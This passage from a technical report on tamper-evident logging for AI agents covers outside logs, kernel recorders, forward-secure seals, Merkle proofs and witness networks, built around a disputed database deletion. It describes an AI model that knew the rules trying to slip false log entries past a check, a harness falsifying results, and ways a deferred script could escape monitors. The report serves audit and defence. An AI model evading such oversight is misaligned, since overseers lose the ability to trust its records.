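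| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses, same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The drop from 37 false alarms to 1 is suspect because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. Most of the 37 involved the last tool output of a run, which never goes back to the model and so never reaches the proxy. The second test is more convincing because nobody could adjust the rules to fit the results.

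The search for omissions produced findings on 15 of the 84 clean records, but the calls it reported really were missing, because SWE-agent had dropped them. The rules raised no false alarms, yet they were strict enough to catch mismatches. When Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean records with the outside log of a different run, every one triggered an alarm.

The scoring script they had committed to in advance found only 3 of the 8 omissions in the third row because it could not properly read one harness's database. After they fixed the decoding, it found all 8. Without that fix, the total would be 47 of 56.

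The comparison was also tested against an AI model that knew the rules and tried to get false entries past it. The original check caught 65 of 100 attempts. The check was repaired after the first 50 attempts, and the repaired version caught all of the next 50. But it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, where the original had flagged none.

A harness can also deceive the model. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the copy of the model traffic contained the same false result. Exit codes revealed the change in all 11 runs where it happened, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs. This is a good reason to record processes as well as conversations.

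The comparison still has gaps. The exit code shows whether a program failed but not what it printed, so the comparison can miss a change to the final output. It also doesn't cover the user's messages, because nobody outside the harness records what the user typed. It would therefore miss an invented "yes, go ahead" in the user's name, which matters a great deal when the dispute is about whether the user approved an action.

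The coding agent's 28-hour run is also about 240 times as long as the longest run in the study. Longer runs need more summaries of earlier work, and aider already left some of its summaries out of its log. The false-alarm rate on runs this long is unknown.

### Where a second writer can stand

A second writer is useful only against people and programs that don't control it. The position also determines which facts it can record.

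| Position | Records | Misses | Sign of a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy on model traffic | What the model asked for and what the harness told it | Whether a command ran | A command ran that no model reply asked for |
| Processes and files on the agent's machine | Programs started, files changed, exit codes | The model's reasons; effects on other machines | The database changed, but no process on the machine accounts for it |
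| Permission gateway for tool calls | Each request and the decision on it | Whether an allowed call ran | A command ran with no decision on file |
| Mail, payment or database gateway | The content and destination of each action | Which user of a shared account was responsible | The recipient has a message that the gateway never carried |
| Model provider | Its own copy of requests and replies | Whether a command ran; calls to other models | The log contains model replies that the provider has no copy of |
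| Counterparty, meaning the service the agent called | What arrived and how the service answered | Everything the agent did elsewhere | The harness logged a call that the service has no record of |

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) place their recorder in the kernel, the core of the operating system on the agent's machine. Every program must go through the kernel to start a process or open a file. They point out that monitoring inside an agent framework is easy to escape, because a single shell command can start programs that the framework never logs. Their system also copies model traffic before encryption. It links the model's replies to the agent's actions by tracing which process started which, looking for actions within half a second of a reply, and matching text such as filenames. It slowed the agent by an average of 2.9% across three coding tasks.

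These links break if the action comes much later. Suppose the coding agent writes a clean-up script at call 66,400 and schedules it to run an hour later. The operating system's scheduler then starts the script, so its process does not descend from the agent's, and the deletion might not match any tool call. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label to each exchange with the model. The label passes to any file the agent writes and then to any program that opens or runs the file. In a test, this traced a scheduled job back to the conversation that created it.

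AgentLoupe slowed its three tasks by 4.5% to 8%. The evidence that it works comes from two case studies, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels get lost or spread to unrelated events.

Zheng and colleagues describe the kernel boundary as "tamper-proof". That is roughly accurate if the agent has no administrator rights, but the operator owns the machine and can switch the recorder off. Kernel recording therefore helps an honest operator check its harness much more than it helps a client check the operator.

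A gateway can block an action until it has stored a record. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that checks each tool call against a policy and returns its decision only after saving it. In 70 runs with crashes, network failures and full disks, the service handled 155,946 requests, and its log contained every decision it returned.

Shaw also ran the system with a database that confirmed each entry before writing it to disk. Even without an attack, crashes erased the records of 7 decisions that the service had already sent out, and every hash chain still verified. An operator could lose the record of call 70,000 this way and honestly believe that its log was complete.

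An entry in such a log does not prove the action happened. In the main test, 287 requests got a recorded decision but no answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the caller had stopped waiting. By default, calls also go ahead without a decision when the service is unreachable, though this leaves a marker. The operator should change that default for destructive commands. The service is fast enough for the coding agent, which needs one decision per second. Running on a laptop, it could give one customer a median of 58.5 per second.

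Mail and payment gateways record the action itself, so their logs are stronger evidence of what happened. These logs can still leave it unclear who sent a message. In Zhao's email example, the mail gateway's log has one more message than the agent's log, but a person could have sent the extra message from the same account.

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for multi-agent systems, places recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory changes and delegated tasks. Each recorder signs its entries with a key in protected hardware and numbers them separately for each channel. Because the harness doesn't assign the numbers, a gap in the sequence reveals a missing entry. This doesn't detect actions that take a route without a recorder, since they leave no gap.

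The model provider's copy of each call is valuable because the operator can't change it. For the 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and each one matched the outside log byte for byte. With two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316. Those copies also matched, but an auditor can't count on getting all of them. If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own servers, this check isn't possible because there is no outside provider to supply copies.

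In Figuera's scheme, the counterparty (the service the agent calls) writes the record as a signed receipt. Each receipt contains hashes of the input and output and a status of success, error or denied, and only the agent's owner can decrypt it. The client could hash the exact command it suspects and check whether it matches the hash in the receipt. If it doesn't match, the receipt reveals little about what the agent sent. The larger problem is that services currently have no reason to issue receipts, as Figuera concedes.

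The extra storage is small by comparison. Dai and colleagues calculate that an outside log needs 1.08 times the space of the harness's own records, including a full copy of those records. In practice their system used 2.78 times, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the system kept each version. At those ratios, the coding agent's 51-megabyte log would need about 55 or 142 megabytes, although full conversations take up far more than 512 bytes per call. The proxy added a median delay of about a millisecond. Privacy is likely to be a bigger problem than disk space, since a second organisation holds sensitive material. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields needed to settle the claim.

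### The deletion at call 70,000

Suppose the client hosts its own database, and the server's log shows "drop database clients" from the agent's account. The client is also a party to the dispute, so its log needs the same protection from later edits as the operator's. If the two logs agree, that is strong evidence, because the parties have opposite interests.

If the deletion command is missing from the harness's log, the auditor can work backwards through the other records. A model reply containing the deletion call would show that the harness left it out of its log. If no reply contains the call, the process log may show that a script sent the command, and file labels may connect the script to something the agent wrote hours earlier. If nothing on the agent's machine contacted the database at the time of the deletion, somebody probably used the account from another machine.

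None of this shows who approved the deletion. The model traffic can show that the harness sent the model a message reporting an approval, but the harness could have sent it without one. Zhao proves that if only the operator's side records approvals, no sound rule can confirm that a person gave one. The client and the operator therefore need a second writer for approvals as well, such as an authorization server that neither the agent nor its team controls. The server should record the exact command, because the client and the operator would dispute what a general permission to "clean up the database" covered.

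An operator with a limited budget could start with the database's log of destructive commands and an independent log of approvals before trying to capture everything the agent does. It should also give the agent a database account that no person uses, so that an unexplained deletion can't be blamed on a colleague with the same password.

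## Sealing entries as they are written

An accurate entry for call 70,000 is useful only if it stays accurate, and an intruder who later takes over the machine that holds it could alter it. Most protection starts with a seal, which is a hash chain, authentication code or signature that the log's writer computes over the entries.

Nian and colleagues' integrity scale has four levels, numbered 0 to 3. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. The scale has no level for authentication codes and does not account for whether an intruder would find the sealing key on the machine. The table below adds both.

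| Construction | Level | What an intruder who controls the machine can do to earlier entries | Who can check the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file | 0 | Change them unnoticed | Nobody |
| Append-only file | 1 | Lift the restriction, then change them unnoticed | Nobody |
| Hash chain | 2 | Change them and recompute the chain | Anyone with an outside copy of a later hash |
| Authentication codes, one fixed key | None | Change them and recompute the tags | Whoever has the key |
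| Authentication codes, new key for each entry | None | Delete them, but not forge them | Whoever has the first key |
| Signatures, one fixed key | 3 | Change them and sign them again | Anyone |
| Signatures, new key for each entry | 3 | Delete them, but not forge them | Anyone |

After an attacker breaks into the machine, a level 3 log whose fixed key is stored there is easier to forge than a log with changing authentication codes, even though the second log has no level.

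The newest entry in a bare hash chain is the easiest to alter, because no later entry contains its hash yet. An intruder who gains access just after call 70,000 is logged can change "drop database" to "read database" by computing a single new hash. The harness then attaches entry 70,001 to the forged version, and the whole chain is consistent. Older entries are safer only if someone outside the system holds a later hash, because a computer can recompute the 1,001 hashes from entry 69,000 to entry 70,000 almost instantly.

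### Replacing the key after every entry

A log has forward security if stealing today's key doesn't help anyone forge yesterday's entries. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme works this way, and the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee first formalized the idea. Newer loggers follow Bellare and Yee's blueprint, which Hoang, Wu and Yuan, in *Faster Yet Safer*, describe in its simplest form. For entry number i, with content Mᵢ and current key Kᵢ, the logger takes three steps:

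1. It computes the tag Tᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, Mᵢ), where MAC is the authentication code.
2. It computes the next key, Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ), where H is a hash function.
3. It erases Kᵢ.

The auditor, who holds K₁, can compute every later key. The intruder who arrives just after call 70,040 would have to reverse 41 hashes to get from key 70,041 back to key 70,000, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse even one.

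The argument holds only if the harness erases its old keys. A dishonest operator can keep a copy of K₁ and reseal the whole log at any time, and so could the auditor. Forward-secure authentication codes therefore help an honest operator protect its log from intruders but do little for a client who suspects the operator. Forward-secure signatures remove the need to trust the auditor, but the client must still trust the operator, which may have kept its first private key.

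Some loggers replace the key less often. Journald, the logging service in the systemd software on almost all modern Linux systems, replaces it every 15 minutes by default if somebody has switched sealing on. At one call per second, 900 entries would share a key. If the periods began with the agent's run, entries 69,301 to 70,200 would share one, so the intruder who arrives after call 70,040 would find the key that seals the deletion. Dörre and Ottenhues explain in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* that the advantage of timed keys is that an auditor can check one period without starting from the first entry.

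### Cutting off the end of the log

Changing the key after each entry doesn't by itself expose truncation, the deletion of entries from the end of a log. KennyLoggings, a Linux logger, stores a readable tag with each entry. If an intruder deletes the last entries, 70,000 to 70,040, along with their tags, the remaining 69,999 still pass verification. Hoang and colleagues mention a workaround in which the auditor asks the machine to seal a known message just before the audit. The machine has already reached key 70,041, so it can't hide the deletion by sealing that message as entry 70,000.

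Their own logger, QuickLog2, uses a single aggregate tag for the whole log. It combines the tags of all entries with exclusive or (XOR), a bit operation that cancels out when applied twice with the same value. To shorten the log to 69,999 entries, the intruder would have to cancel the tags of the 41 deleted entries, but he can't compute those tags because their keys no longer exist. Each entry needs its own key. If two entries shared a key, somebody could swap them without changing the aggregate, because XOR gives the same result in any order.

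An aggregate tag also saves space, since separate tags make a KennyLoggings log about 5% larger. However, it shows only that something changed, not where. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a logger that periodically saves a copy of its aggregate tag for this reason. If those copies were readable, an intruder could cut the log off at one of them and present the old tag as the current one.

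Nitro prevents this by encrypting the copies. It keeps a secret state S and, after each entry, uses a keyed function F to compute a new state F(S, 0) and a new sealing key F(S, 1). To save a tag, it also computes a mask F(S, 2), XORs it with the tag and stores the result. It then overwrites the old state, so a later intruder can't remove the mask. The auditor knows the starting state and can recompute every key and mask. Suppose Nitro saves a tag every 1,000 entries and an intruder changes entry 69,500. The tag saved at 69,000 will match the auditor's and the one saved at 70,000 won't, so the auditor knows the first 69,000 entries are intact.

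Another remedy is to add a closing entry. Schneier and Kelsey put one at the end of a finished log, but a running agent's log isn't finished. Dörre and Ottenhues propose closing each period instead. Their logger marks a period's last sealed block as final and then destroys that period's key, so an intruder who cuts off the end can't create a new final block. The current period remains exposed until it closes.

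### The gap between an event and its entry

A seal protects a log entry only after the logger has computed the seal. On Linux, the kernel typically puts a record of each event in a queue, and another program seals or stores it later. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker who gains administrator rights can remove the records of the break-in while they are still in the queue.

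An attacker can gain administrator rights and kill the logger before it writes a record of the attack to disk. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar timed the three fastest of 15 recent Linux exploits that give an ordinary user administrator rights. These took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds, including the time to kill the logger. Under heavy load, the common loggers auditd and sysdig took between 1 and 10 seconds to write a record to disk. A faster logger, eAudit, took about 75 milliseconds under heavy load but around 7 seconds on an idle machine, because idle processor cores were slow to release their records.

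In response, Paccagnella and colleagues built KennyLoggings, which seals each record inside the kernel before the record enters the queue. An attacker can still delete the record, but the deletion should be detectable.

A harness has a similar gap if it logs a command only after running it. A command that crashes the harness, or gives the agent control of it, might leave no entry. waxseal, an open-source logging library for AI agents, records a tool call before the tool runs.

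Sealing inside the kernel can be slow, partly because KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 compute their seals one after another even on a machine with many cores. Nitro makes three main changes:

- Each processor core has its own key and tag, so the cores can seal records at the same time.
- Records are much shorter. In a mail-server test they averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for auditd.
- Sealed records stay in memory longer before Nitro moves them to disk. This loses no security in its threat model, because an intruder with administrator rights can alter the disk as well as the memory.

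Nitro uses eBPF, a Linux feature that loads small, automatically checked programs into the kernel, so installing it doesn't require rebuilding the operating system. In its developers' tests, which mainly measured the extra processor time used by logging, Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing loggers under stress and 2 to 10 times better on real workloads such as web browsing and file compression.

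Mishra and Sekar, who built a rival logger called WinSeal, also found the older systems slow. KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 made test programs run 6 to 10 times slower on average, even on a single core. The developers of those systems had reported slowdowns of around 10%, and Mishra and Sekar got similar results when they lowered the load to match the developers' tests. An operator should therefore test a logger at the peak load of the system it will run on.

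The harness doesn't need Nitro's speed to log one tool call per second. A second logger in the kernel might, because a single tool call can start a software build that opens thousands of files.

### Missing entries

Zhao and colleagues also measured how many records each logger dropped under heavy load. Three of their seven tests show the range:

| Workload | QuickLog2 | eAudit | eAudit with seals added | Nitro |
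|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 31% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Simulated mail server | 94% | 2% | 36% | 0.4% |
| Constant reading and writing | 98% | 5% | 52% | 2% |

QuickLog2 did badly mainly because it builds on auditd, which discards records when it can't keep up. Adding Nitro's seals to eAudit without redesigning the rest of the system also caused it to lose many records, so the cryptography alone doesn't explain Nitro's result.

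Compiling software is ordinary work for a coding agent. A logger that drops 31% of its records at random has a 31% chance of dropping the one record that shows the database deletion. A dropped record can be worse for the auditor than a forged one, because a forged entry in a well-sealed log fails its check, while a record dropped before sealing leaves nothing to check. An attacker could also flood the logger just before doing something harmful.

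Losing an entry after sealing causes a different problem. KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 advance the key after each entry without storing the key's number, so the auditor has to count entries to work out which key sealed each one. Mishra and Sekar point out that one lost entry makes the count wrong for every later entry. If entry 12 of the agent's 100,000 went missing, the 11 before it would verify and the 99,988 after it would fail. The auditor could not tell from the seals whether anyone had altered entry 70,000.

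WinSeal stores a sequence number in each record and uses it to choose the key, so the records after a lost one still verify. Nitro's aggregate tags depend on every sealed record, so even a small loss after sealing could make a log that no one has tampered with fail its check. Near-zero loss is a big improvement, but an auditor would still want the logger to count the records it drops.

### Hardware that blocks rewriting

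Seals can't stop an intruder from wiping the log, and an auditor who finds it wiped would have to assume that everything on the machine was compromised.

HardLog stores the log on a separate audit device that only accepts additions. The logged machine sends the most critical events there before the program that caused them can continue, and the rest within 15 milliseconds. Two of the three exploits that Mishra and Sekar timed would finish within that limit, so an intruder might still remove some of the less critical records. NoDrop keeps the log on the same machine but uses a feature of Intel processors to isolate the memory that holds it. Its design guarantees that it drops no records.

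To provide this protection, HardLog needs an extra device and a modified operating system, and NoDrop needs particular processors. On average, NoDrop also added more than ten times as much processor time as Nitro. Mishra and Sekar could compare HardLog only through published results, which came from tests with different workloads. They estimate its slowdown at 56% of auditd's, compared with 3.3% for WinSeal.

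WinSeal gets much of the same benefit from an ordinary remote server that lets the logged machine add records but not change them. In 90% of measurements, records were being sent out of the machine's control within 5 milliseconds. This approach depends on a working network connection, so Mishra and Sekar add seals to cover interruptions. Nitro's developers likewise suggest combining seals with storage that nobody can rewrite. The storage would preserve most of the record, and the seals would show which of the last entries an auditor could trust.

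The coding agent's 51-megabyte log would fit easily on a write-once disc, but an operator that owns the disc could write a different log to a second disc and throw the first away.

### Keys and formats in practice

Even a sound scheme can fail because of where it keeps its keys. KennyLoggings saves time by preparing 200,000 keys in advance, enough to cover the coding agent's whole run twice, and keeps them in 3.2 megabytes of kernel memory. An attacker who read that memory before the break-in, perhaps by measuring how the processor behaves, would already have the keys for the entries that record the break-in. QuickLog2 keeps only 48 bytes of secret material, and Nitro needed about 1.2 kilobytes on a machine with 36 cores.

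A more basic problem for agent loggers is that the agent may be able to read the current key. waxseal keeps this key in a file that only one user account can read, which doesn't help if the agent's tools run under the same account. The library's documentation also warns that Python, the language it uses, can't reliably wipe secrets from memory. A copy of an old key might survive there, or in a disk backup, after the logger has tried to destroy it. The harness could avoid some of this by sending its entries to a separate sealing program that runs under another account.

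The next problem is serialisation, which turns an entry's fields into the string of bytes that the logger seals. If the logger simply joins the fields together, an entry with the target "clients" and the note "_old" becomes "clients_old", and so does an entry with the target "clients_old" and an empty note. Somebody could move the boundary between the fields to make it look as if the agent had deleted an old copy rather than "clients" itself, and the seal would still match. To prevent this, the logger can include the length of each field in what it seals. Nitro prevents it by giving the first part of each record a fixed length that depends on the type of event.

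Serialisation can also cause false alarms, because two programs may write the same fields in a different order and get different hashes for the same entry. The auditor needs either the exact original bytes or a strict rule for reproducing them.

Software updates can cause the same trouble on a larger scale. waxseal's documentation describes a production system that added new fields to its hash calculation without recording which version of the calculation had sealed each row. Every older row then failed verification and appeared to have been tampered with. waxseal stores a fingerprint of the format with each entry and checks old entries by the rules they were sealed under. If it doesn't recognise the format, it reports the entry as "unverifiable" rather than as tampered with.

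This is sensible for honest updates, but a forger may be able to exploit it. Based on the order of checks described in the documentation, someone could alter an entry, label it with an invented format and leave the stored hashes unchanged. The check would then return "unverifiable" instead of detecting the forgery. An auditor should accept an "unverifiable" result only if the operator can produce the software version that wrote the entry.

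### The flaw in journald's seals

journald has offered forward-secure sealing since 2012. Dörre and Ottenhues found three ways to defeat it, all of which had been there from the start.

The most serious flaw was in the verification program, which checked for newer entries sealed with an old key but not for older entries sealed with a newer one. An intruder who broke in on Wednesday could rewrite Tuesday's entries and seal them with Wednesday's key, without having to recover Tuesday's destroyed key. The fix was to check that each entry's date falls within the period of the key that sealed it.

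The second flaw let an intruder truncate the log undetected. journald wrote no seal for a 15-minute period without entries, so a deleted seal could not be distinguished from one that was never written. The repaired version accounts for every period. A smaller gap remains because journald also writes a seal when it shuts down. If it shut down and restarted during the last full period before a break-in, an intruder could still remove the entries written after the shutdown.

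The third flaw let an intruder hide entries from a filtered view of the log. journald keeps indexes so that a user can quickly list the entries for one service, but its seals don't cover those indexes, so the verification program reported no problem when one was altered. An auditor of the coding agent would face the same risk when filtering 100,000 calls for destructive commands. It is safer to verify the full log and then build a new index from it.

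Dörre and Ottenhues reported the flaws in January 2023 and wrote patches for all three. Version 255 of systemd, released that December, included the first two patches but not the third. *CVE-2023-31437 Detail*, the US National Vulnerability Database's entry on the index flaw, lists it as disputed and notes that the vendor reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability.

That denial is hard to accept for the first flaw, which let an intruder forge any past entry, something forward security is meant to prevent. An earlier version of the analysis, *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, concludes that the cause was neither a mistake in the theory nor a simple coding error. The documentation mentioned only protection from "unnoticed alteration" and did not define what the verification program had to check. waxseal's developers cite these flaws as the reason for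 several of their own checks. An operator can test any sealed log by forging an old entry with the current key, cutting off the end and hiding an entry from the index, then checking whether the verifier detects each change.

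## Committing the log to timestamping services and witnesses

An operator that holds every key can change entry 70,000 to "read database" on Wednesday and reseal the whole log, and every seal check will still pass. But if the operator had emailed the log's 32-byte root to the client on Tuesday, the client could use it to expose the edit, since nobody knows how to build a different log with the same root. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) gives the general principle that, to show a document existed before some moment, somebody has to cause an event that depends on the document and that others can observe.

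### Linked timestamps

The simplest way to commit the log is to ask a timestamping service to date and sign its hash. But the service could sign a false date as a favour to the operator. Haber and Stornetta (1991) made this much harder in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* by linking customers' timestamps. Each certificate contains a sequence number, the time, the customer's number and hash, and linking information from the previous certificate. The service also tells each customer which customer came next.

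Suppose the operator's root gets certificate 500 on Tuesday, and a bakery gets certificate 501, which contains the operator's hash. On Wednesday the operator can't put a different root into position 500, because the bakery already holds a certificate containing the old one. The operator can't postdate a root either, because a certificate for next Friday would have to contain hashes that customers haven't sent yet. An auditor can check the chain by asking the bakery for certificate 501, the next customer for 502, and so on. The remaining attack is to invent a chain of customers so long that the auditor gives up before reaching the end.

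Publishing a hash from the chain also blocks that attack. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and prints its hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). Anyone with an old copy of the newspaper can check the hash.

Haber and Stornetta's other scheme needs no central service. A random number generator uses the document's hash to pick a set of other users, who each sign the hash and the time. A forger can't choose the signers, and can only keep altering the document until its hash selects users who are all willing to cheat. If half of all users would cheat and the scheme requires 40 signatures, this takes about a trillion attempts on average. The drawback is that all 40 users have to respond promptly.

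They also suggest that a company stamp a log of all its documents every evening, before it knows which ones will turn out to be incriminating. Most of the coding agent's 100,000 entries would suit this method. Entry 70,000 might not, because any of the operator's staff who saw the database disappear would know which entry to change before the evening's stamp.

### Timestamping authorities

Many timestamping authorities follow RFC 3161 (2001). The operator sends the hash, the name of the hash function and usually a random number, which prevents anyone from answering with an old reply. The authority returns a signed token that repeats these and adds the time and a serial number. The standard doesn't link one token to the next, so the auditor has to trust the authority's clock and key. Getting tokens from two or three unrelated authorities makes the date harder to falsify.

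Even an honest timestamping authority can't stop the operator from preparing two logs. On Tuesday evening the operator could write one version with an approval for call 70,000 and one without, and get a genuine timestamp token for each. If the client complained, the operator could produce the version that suited it and delete the other. To rule this out, the auditor needs to know that there was only one root for Tuesday, which requires a list of roots that is the same for everyone who checks it.

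### Proofs from a Merkle tree

People can check such a list without downloading all of it if the log's keeper arranges it as a Merkle tree. Take a log of eight entries with hashes A to H, where AB stands for the hash of A and B together:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | ABCDEFGH |
| Halves | ABCD, EFGH |
| Pairs | AB, CD, EF, GH |
| Entries | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |

An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to the log. Suppose the deletion is the third entry and the client already has the root. The operator sends the entry and three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. The client then does the following:

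1. Hash the entry to get C.
2. Hash C with D to get CD.
3. Hash AB with CD to get ABCD.
4. Hash ABCD with EFGH and compare the result with the root.

If the operator sends an altered entry, step 1 gives a different hash, and nobody knows how to find other values that would produce the same root.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the end of the log. Suppose the auditor has the root from when the log had six entries, A to F. That root is the hash of ABCD and EF, where ABCD is the hash covering the first four entries and EF covers the next two. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends ABCD, EF and GH. The auditor hashes ABCD with EF, which must give the old root, then hashes EF with GH to get EFGH, and ABCD with EFGH, which must give the new root. If the operator had changed the third entry, the two roots would need different values of ABCD.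 The operator can send only one, so at least one check would fail.

Some log sizes require proofs with more hashes than others. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) give an example in which a log grows from three entries to seven and the proof contains five hashes. They also prefix each entry with a 0 and each pair of hashes with a 1 before hashing them. Without these prefixes, someone could pass off two joined hashes as a log entry.

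Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A proof for a log of eight entries needs three hashes, and one for 100,000 entries needs 17, since 2¹⁷ is the first power of two above 100,000. Seventeen 32-byte hashes take up 544 bytes, slightly more than one of the coding agent's log entries. With a plain hash chain, the operator would need to send at least one hash for each of the 30,000 entries after the deletion, or 960 kilobytes.

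The gap in proof size widens in larger logs. Crosby and Wallach replayed four million events from their department's servers 20 times to get a log of 80 million. Their proofs averaged 3,100 bytes, while a hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes. The prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core and spent 83% of its time on signatures. It could produce 8,600 proofs per second for recent events, but only 32 per second for events scattered across the whole log, because it had to fetch the older parts from disk.

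A client with a single dispute could easily handle 960 kilobytes. Trees become worthwhile when many people check the same log or check it often, because with a hash chain, each of them must go through every entry since their last check.

Crosby and Wallach also use the tree to prove that search results are complete. Suppose the harness flags each destructive command. Each hash higher in the tree gets a flag if either hash directly below it has one, and the flags go into the hashes. An auditor who asks for all destructive commands receives the flagged entries, plus one hash for each branch without flags, and can verify that no flagged entry is missing. This would have prevented the attack on journald's unsealed index, which hid entries from a filtered view. The proof doesn't help if the harness never flagged a destructive command in the first place.

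### Transparency logs and their monitors

A transparency log is a list that only accepts additions, looks the same to everyone and comes with inclusion and consistency proofs. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency. Certificate authorities vouch for websites' identities, but an authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can vouch for an impostor. Major browsers therefore check that a certificate comes with signed promises from public logs to list it, so that website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software, has a similar log called Rekor.

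The log regularly signs a new checkpoint. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* explains that newer logs give users an inclusion proof, whereas Certificate Transparency gives them only a promise to include the entry. A user with the entry, the proof and the checkpoint can verify all three offline.

Someone still has to read the entries. Valsorda compares a log without monitors to backups that nobody restores. The client is the natural monitor for the coding agent's log, because it would recognise an approval recorded in its name that it never gave.

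In June 2021, a monitor found that the entries in Yeti 2022, a Certificate Transparency log run by the certificate authority DigiCert, didn't match the root DigiCert had signed. Andrew Ayer, who runs the certificate-monitoring company SSLMate, reported the mismatch on the Certificate Transparency policy mailing list. The apparent cause was a single flipped bit in one stored hash, probably from a hardware fault. DigiCert couldn't correct the hash without contradicting a root it had already signed, so it closed the log to new certificates. A failed proof looks the same whether the cause is a fault or a forgery, so an operator whose log failed this way during a dispute would need a second copy of the log to show which it was.

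An operator shouldn't put raw agent logs in a public log, since nobody can remove an entry later. Publishing hashes is safer, but short, predictable entries are easy to guess. Anyone could hash "drop database clients" and look for a match. Valsorda's keyserver, which lists people's encryption keys by email address, replaces each address with the output of a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check. An agent's operator could instead add a secret random value to each entry before hashing it, or publish only Merkle roots.

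The keyserver also saves each original encryption key before it publishes the hash, because a lost original would look exactly like one the operator was hiding. For the same reason, an agent logging system should save each original entry before it publishes the entry's hash.

### Split views and witnesses

The keeper of a public log can still equivocate by showing different versions of the log to different people, because each version can have its own checkpoint and valid proofs. Crosby and Wallach recommend gossip, in which everyone who receives a checkpoint passes it on to auditors, who then demand consistency proofs between checkpoints. This works if every checkpoint reaches at least one honest auditor. Gossip between one client and one auditor can be a single email, but it is harder to organise among thousands of strangers.

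Witnesses compare checkpoints before users rely on them. A witness needs to store only the latest checkpoint it has seen from each log. To get a new checkpoint countersigned, the log sends the witness a proof that the new checkpoint is consistent with the stored one. The witness signs if the proof is valid, and users reject checkpoints that don't have enough witness signatures. Each signature also includes the time, so a monitor can tell if the log operator is hiding new entries by serving an old checkpoint.

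Witnesses don't read the log's entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* gives the example of a device firmware log, whose witnesses couldn't tell whether the firmware was legitimate. A witness would likewise countersign an AI agent's log even if it were full of invented approvals.

### How many witnesses must be honest

A common rule accepts a checkpoint with signatures from any k of n witnesses. To present a split view, the log operator needs k signatures on each of two conflicting versions. Any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members, who would have to sign both versions. An honest witness refuses to do this, so the rule prevents split views if fewer than 2k − n witnesses are dishonest, or equivalently, if more than 2(n − k) are honest.

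| Signatures required | Honest witnesses needed | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 of 10 | Even 10 are not enough | 7 |
| 7 of 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 0 |

If 7 of 10 witnesses must sign, the two groups share at least four witnesses. If three of the ten are dishonest, at least one of those four is honest, and the split view fails.

Under Valsorda's 2-of-3 rule, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view, although he writes that it takes a colluding quorum. Witnesses A and B each honestly sign the only version they see, and witness C signs both. In his demonstration, one of the three witnesses belongs to Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, which also runs the keyserver. The witnesses therefore protect users if an intruder takes over the keyserver alone, but not if Geomys itself is dishonest. Requiring all three signatures would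 prevent this, but the log could then publish nothing while any witness was offline.

Valsorda points out the problem with 3-of-10 rules and proposes showing monitors signatures from at least 8 of the 10 witnesses at regular intervals. Any group of eight shares at least one member with any group of three, so this works if all ten are honest. To tolerate two dishonest witnesses, monitors would need all ten signatures.

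### Witness networks in 2025 and 2026

Adding a log to the public witness network is now fairly easy. Valsorda built his keyserver's whole transparency system, including witnessing, in under 500 lines of code, and the witnesses add less than a second to each new checkpoint. The coding agent's operator could have witnesses countersign a checkpoint every 100 calls.

Most of the witnesses themselves are less mature. In spring 2026, Google's TrustFabric team was running development and staging witnesses and still preparing its production witness, according to Transparency.dev. It warned that nobody should rely on the development witness, one of the three in Valsorda's demonstration. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* cautions that its witness may well run into bugs and that no alarm wakes anyone if it fails.

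The network operator IPng was also building a production witness in mid-2026. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* reports that the operator tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests per second, so capacity isn't the main obstacle. Independence may be a bigger one, because IPng's witness software, OmniWitness, comes from the same open-source project as the software on Google's witnesses. One bug might therefore affect both.

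Sigstore turned on witnessing for the second version of Rekor in November 2025, shortly after that version launched. However, Sigstore's *Rekor evolution* announced that the first version will remain the default for the foreseeable future. The second version requires users to change their software, and the move to new signature schemes will soon require more changes, so Sigstore wants to avoid disrupting them twice. Operators can opt into the second version now, and those that submit roots to Rekor should check which version they are using.

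A practical way to prepare for a dispute over one client's database is to send each checkpoint to the client, a timestamping authority and two or three witnesses. Some operators also anchor roots on a public blockchain.

### Evidence that has to last for years

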